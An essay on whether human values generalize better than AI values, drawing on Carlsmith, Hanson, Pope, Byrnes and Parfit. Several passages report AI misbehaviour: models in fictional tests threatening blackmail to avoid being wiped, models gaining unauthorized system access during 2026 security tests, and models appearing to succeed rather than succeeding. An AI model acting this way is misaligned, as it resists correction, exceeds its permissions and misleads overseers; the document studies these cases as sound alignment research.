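In extremal Goodhart, a measure tracks the goal under ordinary conditions, but its extreme values occur only under very different conditions, where it may stop tracking the goal. For example, a basketball coach might learn from ordinary players that taller is better. If the coach had then recruited the tallest person on record, the team would have signed Robert Wadlow, who was 8 feet 11 inches tall and needed leg braces to walk.

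Carlsmith explains how this might apply to values. Among ordinary options, one person's preferences usually predict another's fairly well. Extreme optimization searches a much larger set of options, where those preferences may stop predicting each other. If they stop completely, one person's favourite option will be no better for the other than an option picked at random. Most people would consider a random arrangement of matter worthless, because it contains no friends and no music.

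Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is conclusive, because someone still has to show when and why the connection breaks. The conclusion also depends on who is judging, since a person who wanted only that nobody suffer would be content with a universe of rocks.

### Ann and Ben

An invented example shows how people who agree about ordinary options can disagree about extreme ones. Let x be the amount of pleasure an option offers and y the amount of knowledge. Ann values the option at 0.6x + 0.4y, so for her enough pleasure can make up for any lack of knowledge. Ben values it at √(xy), so for him an option with no knowledge is worth nothing, however pleasant it is.

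Ann and Ben first compare three options: (3, 3), (5, 5) and (7, 6). Ann scores them 3, 5 and 6.6, and Ben scores them 3, 5 and about 6.5. They rank all three alike and could easily conclude that they want the same things. Now suppose somebody can divide 100 units between pleasure and knowledge however they like.

| Pleasure, knowledge | Ann's score (highest possible 60) | Ben's score (highest possible 50) |
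|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 75, 25 | 55 | 43 |
| 90, 10 | 58 | 30 |
| 99, 1 | 59.8 | 10 |
| 100, 0 | 60 | 0 |

Ann's favourite division is worth nothing to Ben, although nobody has bribed her and her values haven't changed. So people who seemed to agree can want very different things when they pursue their values to extremes. But Ben's favourite division gives Ann 50 of her 60 points, so compromise can also require little sacrifice.

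Most of the harm to Ben comes from Ann pursuing her last few points. When she moves from (90, 10) to (100, 0), she gains 2 points and he loses 30. If she stopped at 58, Ben would keep more than half of what he could have had.

Ann would choose (10, 0) even with only 10 units to divide freely, so the number of units isn't the cause of the trouble. The difference didn't show in the three earlier options because the better ones had more of both goods, so neither person had to give up knowledge for pleasure. Such differences often don't show in ordinary life either. For example, even someone who cares mostly about pleasure has to learn enough to hold down a job.

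### Is everyone else a paperclip maximizer?

Writers on AI risk often use an imaginary machine that turns all available matter into paperclips as their example of a powerful agent with worthless goals. Carlsmith asks why, if value is fragile, other people wouldn't be just as bad. The argument goes like this:

1. Under extreme optimization, even a slight difference in values makes one agent's ideal future nearly worthless to another.
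2. Anyone who gains enough power will shape the future by extreme optimization.
3. People's values differ at least slightly, and would still differ after long reflection.
4. So if another person gained that much power, the future they made would be nearly worthless to you.

The argument from extremal Goodhart isn't limited to nonhuman minds, so anyone who accepts it has some reason to accept the first premise for people as well as machines. The second premise is a common assumption about superintelligent AI, and a person with superintelligent help might be in much the same position.

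For the third premise, Carlsmith can point to friends who would happily fill the future with one perfect experience repeated over and over, or with people in experience machines, which are both among Yudkowsky's examples of a ruined future. Even people with very similar outlooks can want opposite things at the extremes. Classical and negative utilitarians often read the same blogs and reason in the same style. But classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, so with unlimited power they would fill the universe with bliss, whereas negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering and would be satisfied with an empty universe.

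The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, all the lines follow the same route, so a passenger can take any of them. A passenger who stays on may end up in Richmond or Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map, depending on the line. In Alexander's view, moral systems agree about theft and charity because people developed them all to fit the same familiar cases.

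Selfishness creates a simpler kind of disagreement. Many people mainly want good things for themselves and their families. If Ann and Ben each wanted all 100 units for themselves, an even split would give each half of what they wanted, and no other division would be better for both. Each would give up much more by compromising than when they disagreed about pleasure and knowledge.

Carlsmith argues that if slight differences in values are fatal, the absurd conclusion is that the only safe ruler of the universe would be you, at this exact moment. You couldn't trust even yourself next year, because reading a book or falling in love might have shifted your values a little. Carlsmith doesn't believe this conclusion, and thinks a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. But someone who accepts value fragility and still trusts other people with the future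 needs a further reason for that trust.

### Reasons to trust other people anyway

People might come to share the same values if they thought for long enough, because they have similar bodies, genes and ways of learning. Carlsmith's friends and Yudkowsky, for example, might eventually agree about boredom. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. If similar values diverge when pursued to extremes, people's values would have to match almost exactly. People would also have to agree on what counts as reflecting well.

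Selfishness might matter less if selfish desires can be fully satisfied. Someone who already owns a galaxy may have no personal use for another, and might give the rest to more impartial causes. Carlsmith answers that if this solves the problem for people, developers could try to build machines whose desires can be fully satisfied too.

Another reason for trust is that nobody may ever gain so much power. Carlsmith observes that people had different values long before AI existed, and that they have lived together partly through checks and balances, so they never had to find out what their neighbours would do with absolute power. On this view, much of the danger lies in letting any single agent optimize everything, whatever its values. But dividing power is not enough. If a machine that makes staples and one that makes thumbtacks divided the universe between them, there would be no dictator,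 but the universe would still contain nothing worth having. People with decent values would need enough power to protect what they care about.

One reader of the essay thought that population growth showed a flaw in this reasoning. If it is bad for us when beings with different values join the world, every birth should worry us, since each newcomer has slightly different values and reduces our share of power. Yet the reader doubted that anyone would be better off, even selfishly, in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. This objection is convincing within its limits, because more people means more trade and more inventions, so a person's share of the world's wealth can shrink while the amount they can buy grows.

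But babies arrive with almost no power and grow up among people who can stop them from doing much harm, so we can learn little from population growth about a single agent who gets everything. The reader extended the point to large numbers of AIs slightly smarter than people, but acknowledged that things could go very badly if those AIs were warlike or banded together against humans.

People may also care about one another's choices. Suppose Ann gives Ben's score a tenth of the weight she gives her own, and so maximizes 0.6x + 0.4y + 0.1√(xy). She then chooses roughly (95, 5), which loses her about 1 of her 60 points and gives Ben about 22 of his 50. She still doesn't share his view of knowledge, but her ideal future is no longer worthless to him.

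This works because Ben gains so much from the first few units of knowledge. If they both simply wanted the 100 units for themselves, the same amount of concern would get Ben nothing, because Ann would value every unit ten times as much if she kept it. Ann also has to care about what Ben himself wants. If she went by her own idea of what is good for him, she would think she was being generous by giving him 100 units of pleasure.

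### Hanson's objection about descendants

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) raises a similar difficulty for Yudkowsky and Soares's book. As Hanson summarizes their case, knowing how training or evolution shaped a mind does little to help us predict what it will want in new conditions. For example, it would have been very hard to predict that people would like ice cream. So we can't predict what today's AIs will want once they are powerful, and most things they could want would lead them to kill us. Joy and other valuable states of mind are rare, so the AIs that replaced us probably wouldn't have them.

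Hanson thinks this argument proves far too much, because it applies to any descendants who change, and human beings will go on changing through culture and selection. If we divide the people of the distant future into a small group, "us", and a much larger one, "them", then by the same reasoning we can't predict what they will want, so we should expect them to kill us and ought to prevent such change now. Some people told Hanson that AI is different because it may change faster, or because human desires are harder to reshape. He replied that culture also changes values quickly and makes people quite pliable.

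Hanson also doubts that we lose all influence over AIs after the early stages. People may have a long time to watch how AIs behave and reward what they like. If so, a slight error in an AI's values need not be final, because people can notice it and respond.

Readers disagreed about how unpredictable evolved desires are. One thought a liking for ice cream was foreseeable, because brains recognize useful things by a limited number of features and a new food with those features was likely to please people. Another replied that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasteries from natural selection. Both may be right, if the general kind of error is easier to predict than the particular things people will come to love.

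Hanson's objection is strong against the view that every change in values is fatal, but weaker against the view that the size of the change matters. Our great-grandchildren will probably have human brains and human innate rewards, and an AI may have neither. Carlsmith also makes this contrast in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* But people who think the size of the change matters have to say how large is too large, and neither Yudkowsky's examples nor the argument from extremal Goodhart sets that threshold.

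Yudkowsky now puts less weight on near misses. In a comment Carlsmith quotes, he says the book doesn't rely much on the old fragility thesis, because current methods are too crude to get an AI's values almost right. He expects some of an AI's wants to look roughly right in training but turn out very different elsewhere. Hanson's objection therefore bears more on whether anyone can predict what a trained mind will want than on what happens when two sets of values nearly match.

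### Refusals can be slightly wrong

In the same essay, Carlsmith grants for the sake of argument that goals for the whole future must be almost exactly right if a powerful agent is going to optimize them very hard. He proposes relying instead on motives that lead an agent to refuse certain actions. An agent with a goal for the future looks for the plan that leads to the best outcome, while an agent that refuses to lie rejects any plan that involves lying, even if one lie today would keep it from telling five tomorrow.

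Carlsmith thinks such motives can be somewhat wrong without causing a disaster. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs in some odd cases. The second AI may still behave honestly in every case that actually arises. People already cope with differences like this. Bob and Sally may disagree about whether some far-fetched statement would count as a lie, but someone who trusts Sally to be honest in an unusual situation needn't expect Bob to deceive them.

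Carlsmith compares this to the difference between recognizing cats and designing one. A program whose concept of a cat is slightly wrong can still recognize most cats in new photographs. If it searches for the most catlike image possible, the error is more likely to affect the result. An honest person mostly does something like recognition. They check that an option is honest enough and then choose on other grounds, such as cost or kindness.

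Suppose Ann still wants the highest score for herself but refuses any division that she thinks would leave Ben with less than 25. She will choose about (93, 7). If she overestimates Ben's score by 10 per cent, he will end up with about 23, only slightly below her limit. When she had no such limit, the difference between her values and his left him with nothing.

Carlsmith also expects mistaken refusals to be less dangerous. Almost any ambitious goal for the future gives an agent a reason to seek power, because power helps it achieve that goal. The most "schmonest" action available might be peculiar, but there is no particular reason to think it would involve taking over the world.

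The main weakness of refusals is that an agent that badly wants something will look for the nearest means they don't cover. If Ann can influence her own estimate of Ben's score, she might talk him into saying that he is satisfied and then give him no knowledge. She would have kept to her limit, but it would not have helped Ben. A large enough prize will also outweigh a refusal that is too weak, as it might outweigh the official's scruples. Carlsmith doubts that making refusals absolute is the answer, partly because an agent that must never break a rule may become too cautious to be useful.

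He grants that refusals may be more fragile than he thinks, but says he hasn't seen a good argument for it. His case rests largely on intuition and on how well AI systems already handle unfamiliar inputs, so it is more a reason for hope than a proof.

If he is right, people can live fairly safely under a ruler whose picture of the ideal future they don't share. It would matter more that the ruler reliably refused to rig elections or jail opponents. Voters who disagree about almost everything else can want a president who refuses to do these things. But a president can also look for the closest alternative that these refusals don't rule out, and one who would never rig an election may still find what seem like good reasons to postpone it.

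## Compared with what

A president who postpones an election behaves better than one who cancels it and worse than one who holds it on time. Whether the president's respect for elections held up "well" depends on which of the other two we use for comparison. People who argue about how well human values generalize have measured them against several very different standards, often without saying so, and some of these standards are much easier to meet than others.

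### Genes, honey and ice cream

Yudkowsky and Soares compare what people want with what natural selection favoured, which was leaving more copies of one's genes than rivals did. People do badly by that measure. They use contraception, and they drink sodas whose sweeteners provide almost no energy, although a taste for sweetness probably spread because it led our ancestors to energy-rich food. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a warning to developers. While wanting sweetness and wanting energy led to the same meals, selection could not favour one over the other. The difference mattered only once someone invented low-energy sweeteners.

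Pope replies that this is the wrong comparison. Natural selection shaped the genome, but a person's tastes come from what happens during that person's life. When someone eats ice cream, the sugar and fat set off an innate reward, which makes them more likely to eat it again. Pope doesn't count this as a failure to generalize, because ice cream was part of the person's training and anyone who understands rewards would predict the result.

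A hunter who grew up on the African savanna 50,000 years ago might like honey, and an accountant who grew up in Chicago might like ice cream. They have much the same genes but learned from different experiences, so comparing them doesn't show how the hunter's values generalize. To find that out, we would have to bring the hunter to Chicago at thirty and see who still got a share of the hunter's food, before the hunter had time to learn new habits. Pope adds that two systems trained on different data usually differ more than one system does across settings. If he is right, treating our evolutionary history as our training makes generalization look worse than it is.

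Pope also thinks that natural selection had almost no chance of making people care about genetic fitness as such. Our distant ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not favour a reward circuit that tied their values to it. He compares the task to landing a plane at a particular airport when all one can change is the shape of its body at takeoff. AI developers have far more control, because they can choose the training examples and what to reward in each. The AI will also probably have some concept of human values while they are still training it.

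One critic answered that developers lose much of this control if an AI keeps learning after release, because it will meet situations they never saw and learn from rewards they never checked. They will have chosen the mechanism that gives out rewards but not the rewards themselves, much as natural selection did with us. Another reader suggested never letting a released system learn on its own. It would log unexpected events, and the developers would add them to a simulator and retrain it there. So the evolutionary comparison is more worrying for a machine that learns on its own, as a brain-like AI would, than for one that developers retrain in batches.

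Pope himself concludes from the ice cream example that developers shouldn't reward AIs for bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, because developers often use reward functions that were themselves trained, and don't know exactly what those functions reward.

Optimists also lose some evidence by accepting Pope's reply. If everyone learns their values afresh, the accountant's love for a daughter grew out of evenings spent with her. It is then no more an example of generalization than the taste for ice cream, even though people felt parental love on the savanna and still feel it in Chicago. The long history of parental love does show that human genes and families dependably produce it in many settings, which should interest a developer looking for a way to produce values reliably. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen to one parent's love in conditions unlike those in which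 it formed.

### The drugs people refuse

Turner also thinks that alignment researchers give too much weight to evolution. He thinks the way innate rewards shape a person is a better guide to how rewards will shape an AI, and that process has happened billions of times, with slight variations. He argues that people do not generally end up valuing the rewards themselves. For example, many people expect that heroin would feel wonderful but refuse to try it. Turner takes this as a sign that values don't turn into reward-seeking. Addiction is evidence against this, since some people who try a drug give up their friends, jobs and savings for it.

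This baseline makes "well" an odd word. An engineer who had designed people to seek as much reward as possible would consider everyone who turned down heroin a failure, though their families would disagree.

Refusing heroin is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the drug provides 50 units of reward a day for two years and then kills the user, while an ordinary life provides 5 units a day for fifty years. The drug yields 36,500 units and the ordinary life 91,250, so someone who cared only about reward would also refuse the drug. A better test would be a drug that was just as pleasant but free, legal and harmless, and that left people unable to do anything else for fifty years. Many parents would probably refuse it because they would not see their children grow up. But nobody has faced that choice, and Carlsmith's friends who like the idea of experience machines might accept.

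Pope has an example that avoids this difficulty. The brain constantly trains itself to predict what the eyes will see next, yet hardly anyone wants to sit in a dark room, where the predictions would be nearly perfect. After readers objected, he conceded that he had slightly overstated this, since people may come to dislike surroundings they can't predict. Even so, people seem able to learn from a signal for decades without making it their goal.

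Another critic of the optimists made a deeper objection, calling it a tautology to say that people generalized "correctly" from their innate rewards. We work out what people value largely by watching what they do. If most people had wired electrodes to their sugar circuits, we would say that people value that sensation, and we could still conclude that human values had generalized perfectly.

The claim that human values generalize well is not true by definition if people can fail the test. The critic granted that people's conduct could have turned out closer to their stated values or further from them, and that keeping them decent could have taken more or less policing. For example, someone who promises at twenty never to touch a drug, and turns it down at forty when a friend offers it, has passed a test that many people fail.

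### An agent that wants diamonds

The diamond-seeking variant of AIXI, which looks for diamond in its fifty most likely theories and loses its goal when its beliefs about physics change, is a much easier standard to beat. Suppose that every theory that includes atoms predicts 10 kilograms of diamond from mining and 2 from waiting. If these theories have a combined probability of 90 per cent, and the agent weights its count by probability, mining scores 9 and waiting 1.8. Now suppose new evidence cuts their probability to 0.1 per cent. Mining scores 0.01 and waiting 0.002, so the agent keeps mining just as hard because of theories it almost completely disbelieves. When the last of them drops out of the top fifty, both plans score zero and the agent has no reason to prefer either. Turner points out that nothing has gone wrong from the agent's own point of view. It has updated on the evidence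 and still picks the action with the highest score.

The usual form of AIXI has goals only about its own observations. The variant meant to maximize diamond shows how hard it is to specify a goal about the outside world that survives a change of theory. People, including physicists, do have goals like this, so such goals must be possible.

The comparison with AIXI is hardly fair, though. The designer wrote the agent's goal in the vocabulary of one theory and gave it no way to translate that goal into another. AIXI would also need unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it or put it in charge of anything. A chess player who can keep playing after someone swaps the wooden pieces for plastic ones has a real ability, but that ability is little reason to enter them in a tournament.

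Trained machines may have this ability too. Pope doubts that a change of theory is a serious obstacle for them, or at least thinks that suitable training data could overcome it. A language model trained on text about friendship and quantum physics can describe a friend in the terms of either without losing track of the friend. This suggests that people are no longer the only ones who can do this, though it doesn't show that the model cares about anyone.

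People occasionally end up somewhat like the diamond agent. A monk who has spent thirty years trying to please God and then stops believing in God may feel for a while that all his plans are pointless. He will probably recover, partly because he also cares about the other monks, the garden and the people who come to the gate for food. If this is typical, people may cope with new beliefs partly because they have many values, and few discoveries undermine all of them at once. This would give little reassurance to a developer who needed one particular value to survive, since that value could still be lost.

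### How far training carries over in today's models

Some researchers already think that current AI systems compare well with people. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) imagines choosing between the "coherent extrapolated volition" of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus and that of a median human, which is roughly what each would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. Calling it "a pretty close call", evhub would probably pick Claude but remains very worried about future systems. One reader replied that anyone able to make such a choice would already have solved most of the hard problems. The comparison is also a personal judgement, and nobody has measured either side.

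Experiments can at least show how far a model's training carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to fix a fault in older Claude models. In one fictional test, a model reads a company's emails and learns that an executive who is about to wipe the model is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. Two similar tests gave models a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. To make sure the models had not read about the tests, the team used models whose initial training on text ended before Anthropic published the tests.

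Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22 per cent of trials across the three tests. The team then trained copies of it on different sets of examples, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

| What the examples showed | Amount of text | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| An AI refusing to misbehave in very similar dilemmas | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
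| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advising a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the advice examples, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to give its opinion, while the tests required the AI to act on its own. Yet training on advice worked as well as training on the largest set of near-copies of the tests, using about 1/28 as much text. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated check for misbehaviour. Training on near-copies was less dependable outside the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

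The quality of the advice the model was trained on mattered far more than the fact that it was advice. Kutasov and colleagues had an AI rewrite every answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, and when they left out this step, misbehaviour fell only to 19 per cent. They suspect that a model learns from good answers both how to behave well and why, though they say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

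In another experiment they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The team also found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. Some of its good behaviour seems to have depended on playing the character of Claude, which it could stop doing.

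What a model reads before training on examples can also change what it learns from them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents describing how an AI should behave, then trained them on examples of good conduct. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if they had read different documents. Similarly, a child who already thinks that adults prize honesty and one who thinks they prize obedience may draw different lessons from the same praise.

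### Outside the tests

Evidence from real use is less encouraging. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. Anthropic had deliberately turned off some safeguards for the tests, and a mistake in another organization's set-up had left the models connected to the internet. Britain's AI Security Institute reported a further incident in which it had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

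Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey, who works at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, reports that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the experiments on advice, in which Kutasov and colleagues tried many methods on older models and found a few that carried over well to particular tests. Lindsey is describing how such training tends to turn out. A method that works in a chosen test may still leave gaps that show up only when models do real work.

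Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a different fault. Models often try to look successful rather than succeed, and they seem to barely try on tasks that are very hard to check. Training may reward them for appearing to have done a job, and the habit may carry over into ordinary use. If so, a tendency that nobody wanted has generalized very well.

### Why nobody can rank people and machines

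None of these studies put people through the same tests, and it would be hard to do so fairly. Volunteers playing an employee who finds out about the executive's affair would know they were in no real danger. The human equivalent of being wiped would also be death, and many people would forgive someone who threatened to expose an affair to stop a killing, though the test counts the same threat by a model as misconduct.

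Equal percentages for a model and for people would also mean different things. Suppose a model resorts to blackmail in 3 per cent of trials, and 3 per cent of people would do so in a comparable test. Every copy of the model carries the same risk, so a hundred trials would very likely include at least one case of blackmail (1 − 0.97^100 is about 95 per cent). The other 97 per cent of people might refuse every time. An employer could look for one of those people, but switching to another copy of the model would not reduce the risk.

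It is also unclear which changes in situation are equally large for a person and a model. Being able to send emails on its own may be a drastic change for a model that has mostly learned from conversations, while a person who advises a friend against blackmail and then sits down at a computer has hardly changed situation. A fair comparison would have to match the changes and allow for how well the person and the model behaved before them, which is roughly the purpose of a measure called effective robustness.

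People and models are not independent of each other either, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Claude, for example, once behaved as if it were human by promising to deliver snacks to Anthropic's staff in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Anthropic explains that developers train some human-like behaviour into AI assistants, but that much of it seems to appear without deliberate training. A model that behaves decently in a new situation may be drawing on what people have written about decency. Its success would then be partly evidence that human values generalize well, and some of its failures might also come from people.

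Any ranking could also change quickly. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* includes the view that alignment researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman. Models have since outdone human mathematicians on some famous problems, so the easy period may not last much longer. People have never had a sudden large increase in their own intelligence, so their values haven't been tested under that change.

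### Better than a rival, or good enough

Even if researchers solved all these problems and found that people's values were far more robust than any machine's, it wouldn't follow that anyone should hold unchecked power. If a human ruler makes a disastrous and irreversible choice once in every 1,000 major decisions, and a machine does so once in every 100, the human is ten times as reliable. But if the risks are independent, the human still has only about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding disaster over 1,000 decisions (0.999^1000). Raising that chance to 99 per cent would require an error rate of at most about one in 100,000.

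Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* sets a standard that is sufficient in this sense. It requires that an AI not go rogue even when it could succeed, and an AI that does go rogue fails the standard even if some other system would have been worse.

Optimists sometimes argue that human values generalize better than some alternative when the question is whether they generalize well enough. One optimist was reassured that people hardly ever pretend to be kind for twenty-five years and then turn on those around them. A critic replied that hardly anyone stands to gain much power by doing so. If everyone had a button that would give them control of the world, but only after they had seemed lovely for twenty-five years, the critic thought that some people would certainly go through with it, "though by no means all". Humans would then compare well with a machine that was sure to press the button,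 but that would not be a good reason to give the button to a stranger.

The amount of robustness needed depends on the job. A town can tolerate an official who gets one planning decision in a thousand badly wrong, because a court can overturn it. Carlsmith thinks developers should likewise aim for systems that follow instructions safely rather than for an all-powerful ruler.

In late 2025 he thought that systems as well aligned as those of the time, but somewhat more capable, might be good enough to help researchers make later ones safe. The incidents of the following summer make this look less certain. But people could still investigate those incidents and change how they train and test the models. They might not be able to investigate or correct an unchecked ruler.

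| Baseline | How human values compare | What the verdict licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic fitness | Badly, as contraception and sweeteners show | Expecting that a designer who sets the rewards and then loses control of the training may get unintended values |
| Innate reward | Often well, if "well" means not living for reward, though addiction is an exception | Expecting that a mind can come to value things other than its own reward, whether or not those things are good |
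| The diamond-seeking agent | Much better | Believing that a mind can keep caring about real things when its physics changes |
| Present AI systems | Unknown, for want of a like-for-like test | Borrowing training methods that carry over well, but not ranking people above machines or below them |
| What unchecked power would require | Nobody has shown that people are good enough | Keeping checks on whoever holds power, even if every rival would be worse |

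## By whose standards

A minister who is asked whether her values have survived ten years in office will judge by the values she has now. If she has come to believe that loyalty to the party matters more than a fair contract, she will probably say that office has taught her what is important. Human values in general can just as easily be judged to generalize well if the people who hold them set the standard.

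The critic who called it a tautology to say that people generalize "correctly" from their innate rewards also tried to work out which human traits an optimist would count as failures, but there seemed to be an excuse for every kind of trait.

| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Empathy shows that values generalized well | Laziness is only human, so it belongs among normal human values |
| Rare | Boundless compassion is more than anyone expected, so its rarity is no failure | Psychopathy is an exception, so most people's values generalized well |

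That leaves traits that are both common and terrible. The critic thought we should not expect these, because a society full of them would either collapse or stop thinking of them as terrible. But slavery was common for thousands of years without bringing down the societies that practised it, and most people now consider it terrible. Slave owners would have judged their own values acceptable. So human values can fail to generalize, but it may take someone who doesn't hold those values to point out the failure.

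### What people consult and machines may lack

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes explains why people are often satisfied with their own judgment. Suppose someone describes a strange future and asks whether it is an example of human flourishing. You will think about it from several angles and say yes if it seems good to you, since "flourishing" is largely another word for "good". The concept therefore seems to generalize well "tautologically", as Byrnes puts it, because you judge each new case by the same innate rewards and moral reasoning that made the concept attractive to you.

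A machine may have a concept of human flourishing but no human-like social instincts. Developers might find the pattern that represents that concept inside an AI and turn it into a very strong desire. The pattern is a bundle of associations, which may conflict in an unfamiliar case. Byrnes gives the example of talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith, which fits some ideas of what it means to help a person and clashes with others. A person facing a new case of this kind would keep thinking until they had a feeling about it. Byrnes suggests that a machine without human-like social instincts might settle on a preference almost at random, or form new concepts that it doesn't care about.

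Some readers doubted that today's models are so badly off. One pointed out that Claude already reasons about unfamiliar cases using moral intuitions, which presumably come from a mixture of human writing and later training. Another guessed that after a day's thought, Byrnes's judgments of possible futures would be closer to Claude Opus 4's than to most people's. This reader thought that most people, after much longer reflection, would probably end up closer to Byrnes than to Claude because people share innate rewards, but put the chance at only 70 per cent.

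One alignment researcher tried an experiment that gives Byrnes some support. In an old story, Plato defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes replied by holding up a plucked chicken. Without mentioning a chicken, the researcher told a recent Claude model that Diogenes was gripping a small, pale fellow by the neck and arguing that he was too stupid to be human. Claude answered that the fellow was clearly human. It also recognized the story and recommended using a chicken instead. The researcher thinks people are better at noticing when a description leaves out something important. But this was a single trial, and people given only this description might make the same mistake.

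The reader who defended Claude also questioned how much of morality comes from innate faculties. For most of history, people lived alongside slaves and felt little compassion for them, despite having the same faculties we do. The reader credited much of later moral change to culture and explicit reasoning. Byrnes replied that people absorb a culture because innate drives make them want to, and that every moral movement draws on something innate, such as compassion or spite, which is why nobody campaigns about whether trees have an even or odd number of leaves. But he conceded that he might have been thinking about his original point the wrong way.

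Consulting your own feelings and reasoning ensures only that your verdict fits them. A landowner who reflects and concludes that he deserves his serfs has used much the same faculties as an abolitionist. When a machine applies "flourishing" badly to new cases, people can notice by comparing its verdict with their own, but nobody is in a similar position to check humanity as a whole.

### More than one way to go on

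The critic of the tautology also dislikes the word "misgeneralization", because it suggests that a value has a natural, correct extension, which will happen unless something goes wrong. But the sequence 2, 4, 8 can continue with 16, if each number is double the last, or with 14, if the gaps grow by two. Engineers can often test which continuation was right. If they apply a theory of bridges to a longer span, they will find out whether the bridge stands. There is no similar test of whether kindness should extend to pigs.

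In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith suggests that there may be no objectively correct answer to whether scientists may use pigs in medical experiments. People can still care about answering the question by extending moral ideas in their own way, simply because it is theirs. He adds that they may not understand that way very well, and that different people might extend the same ideas differently even after careful thought.

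A contributor to a 2025 forum discussion argued that humans are the only valid source of how their values extend, but that this doesn't settle the answer, because each person could develop in many ways. A student who is unsure about the pigs, for example, might reach one view after ten years on a farm and another after ten years in an animal hospital, and either would be her own. The contributor thinks the main problem is to find which way of letting people develop most naturally extends who they are, and would start from a particular person at a particular time instead of a mixture of people.

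This seems right but incomplete. An alien could not work out what human kindness implies for pigs without studying humans, but if it studied the student, it would find at least two answers. We have to decide whose judgment counts before we can choose between them.

### The young Russian and his wife

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagined a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise to refuse, even if he changes his mind. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, "I want you to think that I cease to exist." In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. She refuses, because the man she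 made the promise to is no longer there to release her from it.

Parfit approves of her refusal. In his account, a person's survival consists of overlapping chains of psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits. These connections can be strong or weak, so we can speak of earlier and later selves. How much someone should welcome becoming a future self depends on how strong the connections are and on what they think of that self's qualities. Parfit would greatly regret no longer loving the people he loves, but he would be glad if hypnosis removed his laziness and his fear of flying.

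An earlier self can therefore approve of some changes, but only those it already regards as improvements. Suppose the Russian's document gives the land to the male head of each household. Twenty years later he believes that women have an equal claim to it, which never occurred to him when he was young. He asks his wife to revoke the document so that he can write a fairer one, but she has promised to refuse. If the earlier self is the only judge, learning that one of your ideals was mistaken always counts as a failure.

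People can partly avoid this problem by wanting to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Alice, an invented character in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, wants this, so she has a reason to accept changes in her particular values that she can't yet predict. But she still needs some way to tell whether she has discovered something about what is best or her values have been corrupted, and wanting to do what is best doesn't give her one.

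The later self is too lenient a judge, because it would approve of nearly any change that produced it. Byrnes imagines a man in the middle of a years-long disarmament project. Someone offers him a psychedelic drug that would leave him at peace with the world as it is. He refuses because he wants the project to succeed, but if he had accepted, he would probably have been delighted with his decision. When people say they have grown older and wiser, a cynical reply, which Byrnes mentions, is that they are painting the target around the arrow.

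*Parfit and the Russians* (Beck 1989) argues that Parfit can't consistently give the younger man control. On Parfit's view, nobody can bind someone else by a promise, and the middle-aged landowner is a different self, so the young man had no right to sign away that self's inheritance. The wife has probably changed in twenty years too, so her younger self's promise may not bind her. If the socialist she married no longer exists, she may even be his widow. Beck also points out that a man who loses his politics keeps many of his memories, traits and projects, and that the wife made her promise to the whole man. She may still be right to refuse, but the peasants are a better reason to do so than her husband's younger self.

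### Asking a wiser self

We could ask what either Russian would want if he knew more and had thought for longer, instead of choosing between them. Carlsmith has described a view of this kind as something like his best guess about what makes things valuable, though he finds serious problems with it. The view can explain some ordinary mistakes. A man who dotes on a puppy would stop if he knew it was an unfeeling robot, and a woman who is passionate about a cause might reject that passion if she realized she mainly wanted to impress a friend.

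But someone who knew every relevant fact would hardly be human. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that bounce light in complicated patterns. This self can't explain why, but insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether this self has discovered something precious or gone wrong. On this view, the wiser self's preferences determine what is valuable for Carlsmith, so he has no further fact to check.

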